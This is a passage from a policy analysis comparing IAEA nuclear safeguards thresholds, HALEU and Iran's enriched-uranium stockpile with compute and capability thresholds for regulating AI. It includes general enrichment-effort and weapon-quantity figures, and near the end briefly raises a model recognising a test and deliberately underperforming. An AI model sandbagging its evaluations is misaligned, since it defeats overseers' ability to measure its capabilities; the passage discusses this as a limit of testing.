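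This argument is weak if the difficulties that Cosgrove and Read describe make a weapon impractical with any realistic amount of HALEU, because the growth in quantities would then hardly matter. But if that judgment is wrong, a limit on enrichment alone offers no protection, whereas a limit on quantity would keep the consequences small.

The NRC does propose to limit quantity in one case, but its aim is to limit the heat and radioactive material that an accident could release. Under its proposed licensing route for microreactors, a reactor could contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium in total, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. The table compares this limit with other quantity rules, converted to uranium enriched to 19.75 percent.

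| Rule | Amount of uranium at 19.75 percent | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hafstad's cap of 1954 | About 32 kg for a whole country | To keep any country from receiving enough for a weapon |
| Lyman's proposed threshold | About 100 kg | To require the strictest protection against theft |
| IAEA significant quantity | About 380 kg | To set the loss that inspectors should detect |
| NRC's proposed microreactor limit | 10,000 kg for a reactor | To limit the consequences of an accident |

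A reactor could thus qualify for the simpler microreactor licence with about a hundred times the amount at which Lyman wants the strictest protection. The NRC's limit serves a different purpose, so it is not a mistake, but it does not replace the cap that disappeared in 1958.

### What the IAEA could change

The IAEA has kept HALEU in the indirect-use category, with an SQ of 75 kg of uranium-235 and a timeliness goal of one year. The SQ is less clearly a problem than the timeliness goal. At 19.75 percent enrichment, it corresponds to about 380 kg of uranium, within the several hundred to 1,000 kg that Kemp and colleagues consider enough for a weapon. If they are right, inspectors are already looking for a loss of roughly the right size but may not notice it for a year.

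Reclassifying HALEU as direct-use material would change both numbers. Suppose a store holds 2 tonnes at 19.75 percent, divided equally among 100 fuel items. Each item contains 3.95 kg of uranium-235, so a state would have to take 19 items to obtain 75 kg and 7 to obtain 25 kg. If inspectors apply the IAEA's sampling formula at every visit, a 90 percent chance of detection requires the following work.

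| Treatment of the store | SQs in the store | Items to check at each visit | Visits a year | Checks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-use, as now | 5.3 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Direct-use | 15.8 | 29 | 12 | 348 |
| 75 kg SQ with a one-month goal | 5.3 | 12 | 12 | 144 |

Cameras and seals could replace many of these checks, so the real increase would probably be smaller. The table shows why the IAEA might prefer the last option, which would take less than half the work of full reclassification. A one-month goal would address the main danger, that a state might use the material without enriching it further. Keeping the SQ at 75 kg would reflect that a weapon made from HALEU would need much more uranium-235 than one made from weapons-grade uranium.

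The IAEA could begin by setting a shorter detection time, in its state-level approaches, for states that hold tonnes of HALEU. This would not require a new category, and the rules for ordinary reactor fuel could stay the same. Governments that hope to buy or sell the new reactors would have to accept more frequent inspections, and the agency would need money to carry them out.

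## How the numbers are read in the dispute over Iran's uranium

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and nine days later the United States joined in. Both argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to make a nuclear weapon. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent when the attacks began. Officials and journalists usually convert this to about ten bombs by dividing by 42 kg, a figure derived from the agency's significant quantity (SQ) for highly enriched uranium (HEU). The IAEA designed the SQ for planning inspections, but it has become a public measure of how close Iran is to a weapon.

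### The last stock that inspectors could check

The estimate was reliable as of its date. The IAEA based it on Iran's reports, inspections up to 12 June 2025 and how the enrichment plants had been running, according to *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the estimated 440.9 kg, or 98 percent.

The stock stood at 182.3 kg on 26 October 2024, according to B1TV's *Raport secret*, a Romanian account of the agency's figures. The following month Iran offered to stop adding to it, and inspectors confirmed that Iran had begun preparing to do so. By June 2025 the stock had more than doubled.

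The table shows the uranium Iran held as hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. Iran held another 834.4 kg of enriched uranium in other forms. The figures in the last two columns are upper limits because they were calculated as if all the material were at the top of its enrichment range.

| Enriched to up to | Total uranium, 13 June 2025 | Uranium-235 | SQs |
|---|---|---|---|
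| 2 percent | 2,391.1 kg | 47.8 kg | 0.6 |
| 5 percent | 6,024.4 kg | 301.2 kg | 4.0 |
| 20 percent | 184.1 kg | 36.8 kg | 1.5, or 0.5 if just below 20 percent |
| 60 percent | 440.9 kg | 264.5 kg | 10.6 |

The 5 percent stock contained more uranium-235 than the 60 percent stock but counted for less than half as many SQs. In the third row, "up to 20 percent" does not specify whether the material was below 20 percent or exactly at it, a difference that changes the number of SQs by a factor of three.

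Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites. The IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, states that the agency could no longer establish the size, composition or whereabouts of the stock, whether Iran had stopped enriching, or how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) Iran had.

The day before the first attack, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June but had to cancel. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material.

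The strikes may have destroyed some of the uranium, as the Straits Times' *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* assumes. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a little more than 200 kg of the 60 percent material was in tunnels at Isfahan, with some also at Natanz. On 18 November he said the agency could not tell where Iran's unverified material was or what had happened to it, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The US State Department, meanwhile, was offering a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work.

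The 440.9 kg figure therefore describes the stockpile on a single day, but many accounts still treat it as current. *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, a November 2025 Associated Press story on Castanet, says that Iran "maintains a stockpile" of that size, although no one had checked it for five months.

The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that on 13 November 2026 the IAEA told its board it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Tabnak, an Iranian news site that published the text, rightly added that this does not prove a diversion. Two months earlier, the board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its reporting obligations. No rule had required the board to act when the stock passed one SQ or ten.

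### Where the 42 kilograms come from

The SQ for HEU is 25 kg of uranium-235. About 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent contains that much (25 ÷ 0.6). The verified 432.9 kg contained up to 259.7 kg of uranium-235, or 10.4 SQs, and the full estimate of 440.9 kg comes to 10.6 SQs.

News reports usually add the condition that the uranium be enriched further. B1TV, relaying American coverage, says 42 kg is theoretically enough for one weapon if Iran enriches it to 90 percent, and attributes this to the IAEA's definition. But the agency's definition contains no such condition, and 42 kg at 60 percent is one SQ without further enrichment.

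The condition has some historical basis, because the 25 kg began as an estimate for weapons-grade uranium. But if Iran enriched 42 kg further, some uranium-235 would stay behind in the waste, and the product would contain slightly less than one SQ. The popular statement applies the agency's number to a process that the number does not cover, though the error is small for a rough count.

People also differ in how firmly they state the result. Reuters, in the explainer carried by The Straits Times, writes that the stock is enough for ten weapons "if enriched further" and "according to an IAEA yardstick". Grossi told the Associated Press that Iran could build as many as ten bombs if it decided to, but that this did not mean it had one. Moshe Edri, the head of Israel's atomic energy commission, called the material "equivalent to more than 10 nuclear devices", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's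 *Iran has several tons of nuclear material outside IAEA's scope*. All three rely on the same arithmetic, but Edri mentions neither the further enrichment needed nor the decision to build bombs.

### What ten significant quantities leave open

To make weapons, Iran would have to turn the hexafluoride into metal. The IAEA found from satellite images that the 2025 strikes had damaged the conversion plant at Isfahan, including the area for producing uranium metal. The agency's conversion time of one to three weeks for compounds like hexafluoride assumes the necessary plants are ready to run. That is doubtful for Iran after the bombing, unless it has a plant inspectors do not know about.

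The stock is also weak evidence of what the Iranian government intends. Before the attacks, the IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, although the agency and Western governments hold that Iran ran one until 2003. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* describes the agency's May 2025 assessment as clear evidence that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations, but not of a current illicit programme. Iran says its programme is peaceful.

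Dividing by 25 kg also doesn't give the number of possible weapons, because the result, ten, depends on the choice of SQ. With the 3 kg SQ that Cochran and Paine proposed in 1994, the same stock would be 88 SQs.

The count is more useful for comparing one date with another. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew from 4.4 SQs to 10.6 in less than eight months, and the proportional increase would be the same with a larger or smaller SQ. Inspectors can also use the count to work out how much material they have to find.

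### Most of the effort comes before 20 percent

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment as separative work, counted in separative work units. An enrichment plant splits the uranium it receives into a product with a higher concentration of uranium-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with a lower one. The separative work depends on the amounts and enrichments of the incoming uranium, the product and the tails. A plant's capacity is the number of units it can perform in a year. The early stages take the most work because the plant has to process much more material. A kilogram of uranium-235 is spread through about 140 kg of natural uranium, but through only 5 kg at 20 percent enrichment and 1.7 kg at 60 percent.

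Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's fact sheet *Uranium Enrichment* (2021). The fact sheet does not include the calculation, but the standard formula for separative work gives almost the same result. The last column below uses that formula for a plant that starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the tails.

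| Enrichment | Uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 | Share of the effort to reach 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent (natural) | About 3,500 kg | 0 |
| 3.67 percent | 681 kg | 59 percent |
| 20 percent | 125 kg | 89 percent |
| 60 percent | 42 kg | 97 percent |
| 90 percent | 28 kg | 100 percent |

The IAEA classifies uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as direct-use material. Little of the effort needed to reach weapons grade remains at that point, but 20 percent is not a distinct technical step, and a state at 19.75 percent is practically as far along.

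The fact sheet gives the 90 percent figure as the simple answer to why the line matters. The figure is a reasonable guide to how much warning other governments would have. It does not explain why the line is at 20 percent, since more than half the effort is already done by the time uranium reaches the enrichment of ordinary reactor fuel. Lawrence Hafstad did not argue from enrichment effort in 1954, because he was worried about states using the uranium as delivered.

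### The limits in the 2015 deal

China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with Iran on 14 July 2015. It capped enrichment at 3.67 percent, enough for power-reactor fuel, and limited Iran's stock to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level, which contains about 203 kg of uranium and 7.4 kg of uranium-235. That much uranium-235 is a tenth of an SQ, and not much more than the 6.2 kg that Hafstad would have let a country hold at 20 percent. By June 2025 Iran had almost 50 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed.

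Together, the two limits left Iran with so little enriched uranium that it would have had to do nearly all the separative work for a weapon from the beginning. The deal also restricted the centrifuges it could use for this work. The IAEA's list of Iran's commitments includes enrichment capacity, centrifuge research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, along with reprocessing and heavy water.

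A rule that only forbade enrichment to 20 percent or more would have left Iran much closer to a weapon. Iran could have kept tonnes of uranium at 19.75 percent, with almost nine tenths of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium already done, and the IAEA would have classed all of it as indirect-use material, to be checked within a year. This is a criticism only of those who treat 20 percent as a safe stopping point for a country with its own centrifuges, because the IAEA never meant its line to slow a state's enrichment.

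The deal's more complete set of limits was also more fragile. President Trump withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018. A year later Iran began to abandon its commitments step by step, and by 23 February 2021 it had stopped implementing them. In June 2022 Iran had the IAEA's additional monitoring equipment removed, and the agency says it will never be able to reconstruct what happened to the centrifuges and their parts after that. The SQ and the 20 percent line stayed in force throughout because they did not depend on an agreement between the United States and Iran.

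### How governments reacted to 20 and 60 percent

Iran first enriched uranium to 20 percent in February 2010. It had a civilian explanation, since the Tehran Research Reactor runs on fuel at that level. But in resolution 1929, adopted that June, the UN Security Council noted the step with serious concern, partly because Iran had not given inspectors enough notice to adjust their procedures. Iran stopped enriching to 20 percent under an interim agreement in 2014, resumed in January 2021 and began enriching to 60 percent that April.

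Western governments reject the civilian explanation for Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium. The EU told the IAEA's board in 2026 that there was "no credible civilian justification" for it. The Times of Israel goes further and writes that such uranium has no peaceful purpose. That is wrong as a general statement, because some research reactors run on fuel enriched to 93 percent. The objection to Iran's material is that Iran has no reactor that needs it.

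Uranium enriched to 60 percent alarms governments much more than uranium enriched to 20 percent, though the IAEA's categories treat the two alike. The work remaining to reach weapon grade explains this better than the work already done. Going from 20 to 60 percent adds only 8 percentage points to the work done, but it cuts the remaining work from about 11 percent of the total to about 3, so a state at 60 percent needs far less time or far fewer centrifuges to finish. Analysts outside government often measure this directly. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, estimate how much weapon-grade uranium Iran could produce, instead of counting what it has in significant quantities.

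In its June 2026 report, the agency also went beyond its categories by singling out Iran as the only party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons that has produced and accumulated uranium enriched to up to 60 percent.

In June 2026 the United States and Iran agreed on a framework for ending the war that had begun in February. It included possibly diluting the HEU under IAEA supervision, but by September nothing had come of it, according to cash.ch's *IAEA*. If all 440.9 kg still exists, diluting it to just under 20 percent would reduce the count from 10.6 SQs to 3.5, but almost nine tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade would already be done. Diluting it to 3.67 percent would also leave 3.5 SQs, so negotiators who looked only at the SQ count would miss that Iran would have to repeat much more of the work.

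In October Vice President JD Vance demanded a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's enrichment capacity but did not say whether he meant purity, output or the number of plants. Inspectors would first have to measure what is left. Before the IAEA board met in November, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would get no access until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met.

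## What the precedent shows about fixed thresholds for AI

Governments that want to regulate the most capable AI models have to decide which models those are. No instrument measures how dangerous a model is, so they need a proxy for danger, as the IAEA did. The European Union, California and New York use the amount of computation used to train a model as their proxy. Leading AI companies instead set capability thresholds and test whether a model has reached them.

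### Training compute in law

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, or parameters. Developers train the model by running data through it and adjusting the weights. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 chips for a week, or about 1,000 for a year.

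Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Commission's research service, lists the provider's resulting duties. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

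The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require measures against a risk, and ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market, according to its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Amendments that took effect a week earlier postponed other parts of the Act but left the duties on general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

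California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Developers of models above it must tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report on a new model when they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same 10^26 threshold.

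The 10^26 figure is older than both laws. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used it in October 2023 to decide which developers had to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the states kept the figure, much as the IAEA kept the 8 kg figure for plutonium from a cost estimate that had served another purpose.

### Capability levels in company policies

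OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability levels for several kinds of danger. In its April 2025 version, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Models at the level below, "High", need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. In September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get access to its full cyber capabilities.

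Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic's policy links such thresholds to stronger protections, but Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if the protections were inadequate.

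A capability level describes what a model can do, which is only an indirect measure of how much harm is likely. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that companies do not seem to use risk thresholds, which would set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they are prepared to accept. They recommend that companies define such thresholds and use them to set capability levels, but make decisions mainly by the capability levels because risk estimates are so uncertain. A company that did this would have to publish the judgment behind its threshold, which the IAEA has never fully done for the SQ.

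### What others have compared

Many authors compare AI with nuclear technology, but most ask whether inspectors could verify an agreement and say little about where to set a threshold. No one appears to have published a comparison of compute thresholds with the SQ or the 20 percent enrichment line, so specialists have not yet tested the comparisons below in print.

The closest published comparison is with enrichment in general. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) likens training a model to enriching uranium, with an AI chip corresponding to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium", so the chip corresponds to the uranium instead of the centrifuge.

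Legal compute thresholds for AI count the operations used to train a model, not the chips, which training does not use up. The closest nuclear counterpart of training compute is therefore separative work, a measure of the effort of enrichment. The IAEA sets no threshold for separative work. Its significant quantities and 20 percent line both describe the resulting material, which inspectors can weigh and analyse. A regulator who counts operations knows how much computation went into a model but still has to find out what the model can do.

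The most detailed study of the nuclear precedent is Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which he wrote mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. Baker examines how governments might verify rules on AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties would be no worse than those governments overcame in nuclear arms control. That preparation includes developing ways to check what chips have done without exposing the data or software on them.

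Baker also describes the problems an inflexible system can cause. The negotiators of comprehensive safeguards agreements gave the IAEA little ability to find secret facilities. Some apparently assumed that intelligence agencies would report them, and others that few states could build a complete fuel supply of their own. When Iraq proved them wrong, the agency could adopt some improvements under its existing powers, but the Additional Protocol needed each state's consent and spread slowly. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI, with powers that governments can easily extend.

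He does not discuss the SQ as a number, but his point applies to it. A threshold rests on assumptions about technology, and those assumptions may prove wrong, so it matters who can change the threshold and how quickly.

### Five questions for both fields

The table puts the same questions to the SQ, the EU's compute threshold and OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity.

| Question | Significant quantity | EU compute threshold | OpenAI's Critical level |
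|---|---|---|---|
| What harm lies behind it? | A state makes a nuclear explosive | Systemic risk from models as capable as the most advanced | Cyberattacks on well-defended systems |
| Whose ability does it assume? | A state making its first weapon | Nobody's in particular | The model's own |
| What gets added up? | Material at a plant or, in newer plans, across a state | Compute from all stages of training one model | Nothing |
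| What does crossing it trigger? | Nothing for the holder | Duties for the provider | Safeguards during development |
| Who may revise it? | The IAEA and its member states | The European Commission | OpenAI |

The EU threshold differs most from the SQ in the first row. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This definition ranks models against each other but does not measure how much harm they could do. Erben and colleagues write that 10^25 was "likely established" to capture the leading models at the time of drafting. They had to infer this even though they were advising the Commission, which applies the threshold, so the derivation of 10^25 is hardly better documented than that of the 8 kg.

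The compute threshold also assumes no particular adversary. Heim and Koessler mention adversaries only as a reason to revise the number later, for instance if more people become willing and able to misuse AI, or if society gets better at coping with attacks. Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5, by contrast, specifies an adversary with considerable resources. Critics can challenge that assumption directly, as Cochran and Paine challenged the IAEA's assumption that the adversary is a beginner. An experiment finding that novices gained little from a model would not settle what a well-funded laboratory could do with it.

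### Adding up compute

Lawrence Hafstad treated all the uranium that a country received as one stock, while American regulators later looked at each site separately. The EU counts compute for each model separately and does not add up the totals for a company's different models. Each model's count includes the compute for generating synthetic training data and for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

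Experts disagree even about which computation to count for a single model. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first phase. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent to that, though it added about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. Other companies may also fine-tune the same model many times. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly changes the weights of the released model, unless it meets defined criteria for exclusion. They point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of the compute budget for its R1 model on training after pre-training.

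The difference can decide whether the law applies. If a developer uses 9 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and splits its budget as DeepSeek did, the total is about 1.1 × 10^25, which exceeds the EU threshold even though pre-training alone does not.

Developers can also avoid a threshold that applies to each model separately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including distillation (training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one) and spreading a training run across reporting boundaries. Spreading a run resembles a state combining plutonium from two stores that each hold less than an SQ. The IAEA has accounts for both stores, but a regulator that receives reports only from developers above a threshold has no accounts for those below it.

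Compute used after training, which developers call inference compute, also affects what a model can do. Some models give better answers when they perform more operations on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a user could in this way make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as one trained above it, though an older model may stop improving with more compute. The article finds no easy remedy, because a threshold that included inference compute would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself.

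Uranium at 19.75 percent raises a similar problem in a state with centrifuges, so the 2015 deal with Iran limited enrichment capacity too. The American executive order also set a threshold for capacity, requiring reports on computing clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would reach 10^25 operations in about 28 hours and 10^26 in under 12 days. The EU presumption has a threshold only for training compute.

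### What crossing the threshold triggers

Under the EU AI Act, a company takes on new duties as soon as it uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model, whereas a state takes on none by acquiring an SQ. In this respect the EU threshold is closer to the Category I limits for nuclear material, above which the strictest security requirements apply.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes an international system for AI in which a training run above an agreed compute threshold would trigger closer scrutiny, "the functional equivalent of special inspections". The IAEA does not use the SQ to trigger special inspections. Several other triggers in the proposal are closer to safeguards practice, such as a missing report or a pattern of chip use that does not fit what the operator declared. These suggest that someone may be hiding something, whereas a large training run may be openly declared.

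The AI Act allows exceptions on both sides of its compute threshold. Providers may contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that a model above 10^25 does not present such risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This matches Heim and Koessler's view that a compute threshold should work as an initial filter. Under their proposal, a company whose model crosses the threshold would have to inform the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which precautions are necessary.

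The European Commission can still designate a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 operations, but it first has to learn that the model exists, and developers have to notify it only about models above the threshold. The 20 percent line has no comparable provision for uranium enriched to just below it, however much a company orders.

AI companies may well design models to fall just below a fixed threshold, as reactor designers did with fuel enriched to 19.75 percent. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition of compute gives developers a reason to design models that technically comply with the rule but evade its purpose.

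### Who may change the number

Most of the AI Act can change only through the full legislative procedure. The compute threshold is an exception, as an explanation of the Act hosted by ITM (2025) points out. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance after algorithms or hardware improve.

Governments and experts have urged the EU to raise its threshold for "systemic" AI models. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26, because 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted regulators to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models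 and review the threshold twice a year.

The Commission has been slow to revise the threshold. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of it among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The consolidated law of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25, so the Commission had not used its power to change it by the time it could impose fines.

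The delay resembles the IAEA's, but the pressures differ. Keeping the SQ suited countries with large nuclear industries. In the EU, keeping the threshold fixed brings more companies under the rules every year, so the regulated industry has a growing interest in changing it. The EU threshold is therefore less likely than the SQ to last for decades, and any change will probably raise it.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast that 165 models will have exceeded 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will have exceeded 10^26. Even the higher threshold would then capture far more models than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues had in mind. The forecast is uncertain because it assumes that companies will keep building larger models much as they have so far.

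Starting in 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definition, but only the legislature can change it. AI companies can revise their capability levels, and the measures those levels trigger, whenever they like. This lets them respond quickly to a new danger, but also relax a commitment just as it becomes expensive.

### Models can be copied

The IAEA's accounts work because stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory that inspectors may notice. Someone who steals an AI model copies its weights and leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show no equivalent of "material unaccounted for."

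The copy also gives its holder the result of the training without the compute. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to a developer releasing weights to the public, after which someone with moderate expertise can skip the large training run. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) similarly contrasts the rare materials that nuclear technology needs with models that spread cheaply. A government can use a compute threshold to identify who made a powerful model, but not who else has a copy.

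Many proposals concentrate on chips because they are easier to control. Baker notes that fewer companies and places are involved in making advanced chips than in producing and processing uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that large AI data centres are as detectable as nuclear power plants, citing a 960-megawatt site that has both. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), drawing on Sastry and colleagues, notes that the analogy is limited because chips emit no radiation, which makes smuggled ones harder to find than uranium. Baker adds that inspectors can swab surfaces in an enrichment plant to learn what happened there, but cannot do this in a data centre.

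### The compute needed for a given capability falls

The properties of uranium-235 have not changed since 1954, but more people now know how to use it, and critics of the SQ and the 20 percent line have cited this spread of knowledge. Training compute becomes outdated as a proxy for AI capability much faster than these uranium measures do as proxies for nuclear danger, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

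Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The table applies those rates to a model that needed 10^25 operations in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the Act.

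| Time for the required compute to halve | Operations needed in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 5 months | 9 × 10^22 |
| 8 months | 5 × 10^23 |
| 14 months | 2 × 10^24 |

If the trend continued, a threshold would have had to fall to between a fifth and about a hundredth of its original value in less than three years to keep capturing the same capability.

Efficiency may not improve equally for small and large models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. When they tested individual improvements in small models and added others from the literature, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the remaining gain that they could explain came from a new type of model, the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. They concluded that small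 models had progressed much more slowly than people assumed. A 100-fold gain over those 11 years means the required compute halved only about every 20 months. This matters for thresholds because the worry is that someone with little compute will match an older, larger model.

Regulators have a reason to lower the threshold, because capable models can be trained with less compute, and a reason to raise it, because a growing number of models exceed it. According to a statement quoted by Pinsent Masons, many models have probably passed the threshold, while DeepSeek has matched the capabilities of leading models with less compute. If a regulator changes only the number, a threshold of 10^26 will miss more small but capable models, and one of 10^24 will require the regulator to examine many harmless ones.

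Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that the proxy is crude but think she overlooks what the thresholds are for. If a threshold only selects models for closer examination, it can misclassify many of them without much harm, as long as the examination is good and regulators keep the threshold up to date.

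Their reply works for harmless models above the line, because a provider can have such a model tested and then contest the presumption. It is weaker for dangerous models below the line, because the filter never selects them for testing. Heim and Koessler report that improvements after the main training phase can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10^25.

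### Tests of capability

Capability levels avoid some of these problems. If a small model can carry out a serious cyberattack, a good test will reveal it, however little compute the training took. But it is hard to agree on what a good test is.

Two laboratories that measure the same uranium sample should find nearly the same enrichment level. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that trained experts can independently check such measurements against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet offer evidence that all experts would accept.

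*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as whoever built the plant, whereas someone testing an AI system's capabilities may need to be as capable as the system. This is most worrying if a model can recognise a test and deliberately do badly. It is less of a problem for simpler questions, such as whether a model has broken into a particular computer, because an examiner can verify a break-in without knowing how to carry one out.

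Anthropic's decision on CB-2 shows that applying a threshold can take considerable judgment even after testing. The company found that Mythos 5 could significantly help a well-resourced group, yet placed it below the threshold. These findings can be consistent if the threshold requires more than significant help, but outsiders cannot check the decision by repeating a measurement. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome. With uranium, people argue about what a state could do with material enriched to 19.75 percent, but they rarely dispute the enrichment level itself.

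### The case for fixed numbers

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly because a regulator can use them early. Developers can estimate training compute before they begin and know it before release, while there is still time to prepare, whereas capability tests require an existing model. Compute is also inexpensive to calculate, and it rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold spares small companies.

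Others can also check the figure for training compute. Erben and colleagues want providers to report it in two ways. The first multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed used, and the training time. If 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second run at 40 percent of that speed for 30 days, they perform about 10^25 operations. The second uses a common rule of thumb, which multiplies the number of parameters in the model by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, this also gives about 10^25. If a provider's two figures were far apart, the regulator would have a reason to ask questions, as an inspector does when a plant's books and measurements disagree.

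Small errors matter less in measuring training compute than in nuclear accounting. A 1 percent error at a large reprocessing plant is 80 kg of plutonium, or ten SQs. A 20 percent error in training compute affects only models close to the threshold. Heim and Koessler think the exact counting method is unimportant while the compute used for leading models grows about fourfold each year.

That assumes the report is honest or that somebody has checked it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, none of the existing rules has an independent technical way to verify that reported compute is correct or that developers have disclosed every relevant training run. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could supply data on large customers, regulators could keep a register of large computing clusters, and employees who report violations should have legal protection. They also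 say it is unclear whether the AI Act lets anyone demand the data from cloud companies. Training compute can therefore be checked in principle, but regulators have not built the equivalent of IAEA inspections.

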